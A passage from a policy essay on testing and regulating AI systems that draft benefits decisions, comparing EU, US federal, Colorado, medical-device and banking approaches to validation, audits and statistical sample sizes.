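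M-25-21 doesn't bind state governments, which run many American benefits. Colorado had gone furthest in regulating consequential uses of AI, but its 2024 law never took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) reports that a new law replaced it in May and will apply from 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it.

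Colorado's new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions. It concentrates on notice, records and human review rather than the 2024 law's broad duties to manage risk, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. The state's attorney general still has to write rules on what organisations must disclose, and Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* gives the same January deadline for those rules. People will have a better chance of challenging a wrong decision, but human review afterwards helps only those who ask for it, so it can't replace testing the tool beforehand.

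The White House accord, which President Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, covers developers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control: safeguards during training and deployment, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the board. The accord creates no legal requirement, though Trump called it morally binding. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December and set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

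These auditors will do little to directly help the benefits office. The accord concentrates on dangers such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems, so a developer could pass its audit with a model that regularly picks the wrong transitional rule.

### What the rules leave open

A developer can't foresee every combination of skills its customers will need, and the customers often can't inspect the model. Under the Digital Omnibus, if a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system, the original provider must now supply technical documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it clearly stated that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

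A developer can therefore avoid the duty to help with a sentence in its terms of use. An office that ignored the sentence would have all of a provider's duties but no right to the developer's help. The exception is fair to a developer that never wanted the business, but less fair if the developer also markets its system to governments. Where a company supplies a model for a high-risk system, it and the system's provider must agree in writing what information and access the provider will get. A small office may have little power to negotiate that agreement.

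The rules also give very little guidance on how many test cases are enough. Suppose a provider sets a threshold of 2 per cent wrong letters, tests 50 claims and finds one error. The observed rate is 2 per cent, so the provider might declare that the system has passed. But a system that gets 5 per cent of letters wrong would make no more than one error in 50 claims 28 per cent of the time. By the rule of three, the provider would need about 150 claims without an error to be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is no more than 2 per cent.

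The word "probabilistic" in Article 9 may mean that a provider has to allow for chance in this way. The Article doesn't specify this, but the delayed technical standards could. M-25-21 gives no number either. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found a related gap in how OMB's guidance deals with privacy. Collins (2026), in *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance*, reports that the guidance did not clearly explain how to evaluate and audit systems that process sensitive information, and that experts pointed to a lack of standard performance measures.

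A single legal threshold would not suit every use, because errors do far more harm in some than in others. But a rule could require providers to report the number of test cases, how they chose them, the observed error rate and its upper confidence limit. This would cost almost nothing, and a buyer could then see, for example, that a 2 per cent error rate was measured on 50 claims.

The rules also leave unclear when a change to the model invalidates an old test. Under M-25-21, a modification is significant if it alters the system's impact enough to make earlier evaluations misleading. Under the AI Act, a modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in its original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. Both definitions are sensible but partly circular, because the office has to test the new version to learn whether it needed testing. A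 developer might call an update minor after checking its own benchmarks, which may contain nothing like a benefits claim.

### Two models from medicine and banking

Medical regulators handle updates better. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally authorises a device on evidence about one version, but a 2022 statute lets the maker also submit a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's final guidance for AI software, from December 2024, describes three parts of the plan: the changes the maker intends to make, a protocol for developing and testing each one, and an assessment of the benefits and risks. The protocol states what results each change must achieve. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker needs no new application for planned changes that achieve those results.

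This avoids the circular definition, because the maker and the regulator decide which changes need which tests before either knows the results. The AI Act allows something similar, since a change the provider planned for in its original assessment doesn't count as a substantial modification. The office could list a newer version of the same model as a planned change and specify the claims, the graders and how many errors would block it. The plan wouldn't cover a new tool that can alter payments, which would require a full trial.

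The approach works best for an organisation that controls its own software. Suppose the office rents its model and the new version fails the office's test on 29 June. If the developer withdraws the old version on 30 June, the office is left with no approved system. The contract would have to keep both versions available long enough for the office to test the new one and, if it fails, look for another supplier.

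Banks have long used models they cannot inspect. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervise American banks, issued guidance on the models banks use to set prices, grant loans and estimate losses. It called for "effective challenge", in which competent people who did not build a model, and who have enough influence to get it changed, look for its weaknesses. They were to examine its design, monitor its use and compare its predictions with what happened.

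The supervisors expected the same for models that banks bought. A vendor should supply evidence of how it developed and tested its product, and the bank should still validate its own use of it. If the vendor kept the code secret, the bank should rely more on its own tests, such as changing the inputs and comparing the outputs with those of other models. The bank also needed a plan in case it lost the vendor's support.

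This approach would suit the benefits office well. If a supplier kept details of its model secret, the office would have reason to do more of its own testing, whereas a deployer under the AI Act can rely on the supplier's figure. But a bank has two incentives that the office lacks. It loses its own money when a bad model approves bad loans, and supervisors regularly examine its work. The office's errors mostly harm claimants, so it would need an outside body to examine its work regularly.

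Validation is also expensive. In October 2025 the Comptroller's office reminded community banks that they could base the extent and frequency of validation on their size and the risk of each model. Any similar duty for public offices would need the same flexibility.

### Sharing results, and who can afford to test

Many proposals would require the deployer to test a system for its particular use, as M-25-21 already does. The usual objection is cost. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the Omnibus changes were mostly cosmetic and meant to buy time. The Omnibus does reduce paperwork for smaller companies through simpler forms and lighter quality management requirements, but without finished standards, small suppliers still have to work out which tests will satisfy the Act.

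A test costs about the same whatever the size of the office, but the harm it can prevent grows with the number of claims. If an officer takes 40 minutes to grade a claim and costs £30 an hour, grading 300 claims takes 200 hours and costs £6,000, which is trivial for an office that handles 100,000 claims a year.

A town council might handle only 2,000 claims a year. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that it has a 30 per cent chance of getting the worse version of the system, which loses £15 a claim. If the council uses the system untested and never checks it, the expected loss over two years is £18,000, so the test is still worth paying for. With 500 claims a year, the expected loss is only £4,500, and the test would cost more than it could be expected to save. But a wrong award would harm each claimant just as much, so this is a reason to find a cheaper test rather than go without one.

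Small councils can each do less grading if they share the work. Twenty councils that apply the same rules with the same system could each grade 15 claims, which takes ten hours, and pool the results. The pooled results show only the average across councils, so each council should also grade some claims of any kind that the others rarely see.

Developers could also share results for each kind of task and failures that other customers have reported. If one customer found that a model confuses two dates, the developer could then warn the others. Developers object that such details can reveal trade secrets, and Collins notes that OMB has cautioned agencies against making vendors disclose sensitive technical information. Publishing the test questions would also make them less reliable for future tests. A summary of failures by kind of task avoids most of these problems because it reveals neither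 how the model works nor the test questions.

An independent auditor could see confidential evidence without publishing it. Amodei and others want outsiders to test frontier models, and the White House accord is a voluntary step toward this. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method. If a company chooses and pays its own auditor, it has an incentive to pick a lenient one, and buyers can't compare two audits that used different methods.

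New York City's experience suggests that an audit rule can fail even earlier. Since 2023 the city has required employers to commission independent bias audits of certain automated hiring tools and publish the results. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits for 18. The others may still have complied, because employers decide for themselves whether a tool influences hiring enough to be covered by the law. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether one was required.

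The same difficulty affects any law that scales its duties to the possible harm. Such scaling is reasonable, since a tool that corrects spelling doesn't need a full trial. But the AI Act's exemption for preparatory tasks, Colorado's "materially influence" standard and OMB's "principal basis" standard all depend on how much of the decision a person really makes, and the organisation that would have to pay for the tests is usually the first to judge that.

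If an office wants lighter duties because its officers review every draft letter, regulators could first ask for evidence that the officers catch errors. If the officers caught 59 planted errors in a row, including misleading dates, the office could be 95 per cent confident that they miss fewer than 5 per cent of such errors. Even a small council could run this test. If the officers failed, the office would have to test the system as though nobody were checking the letters.
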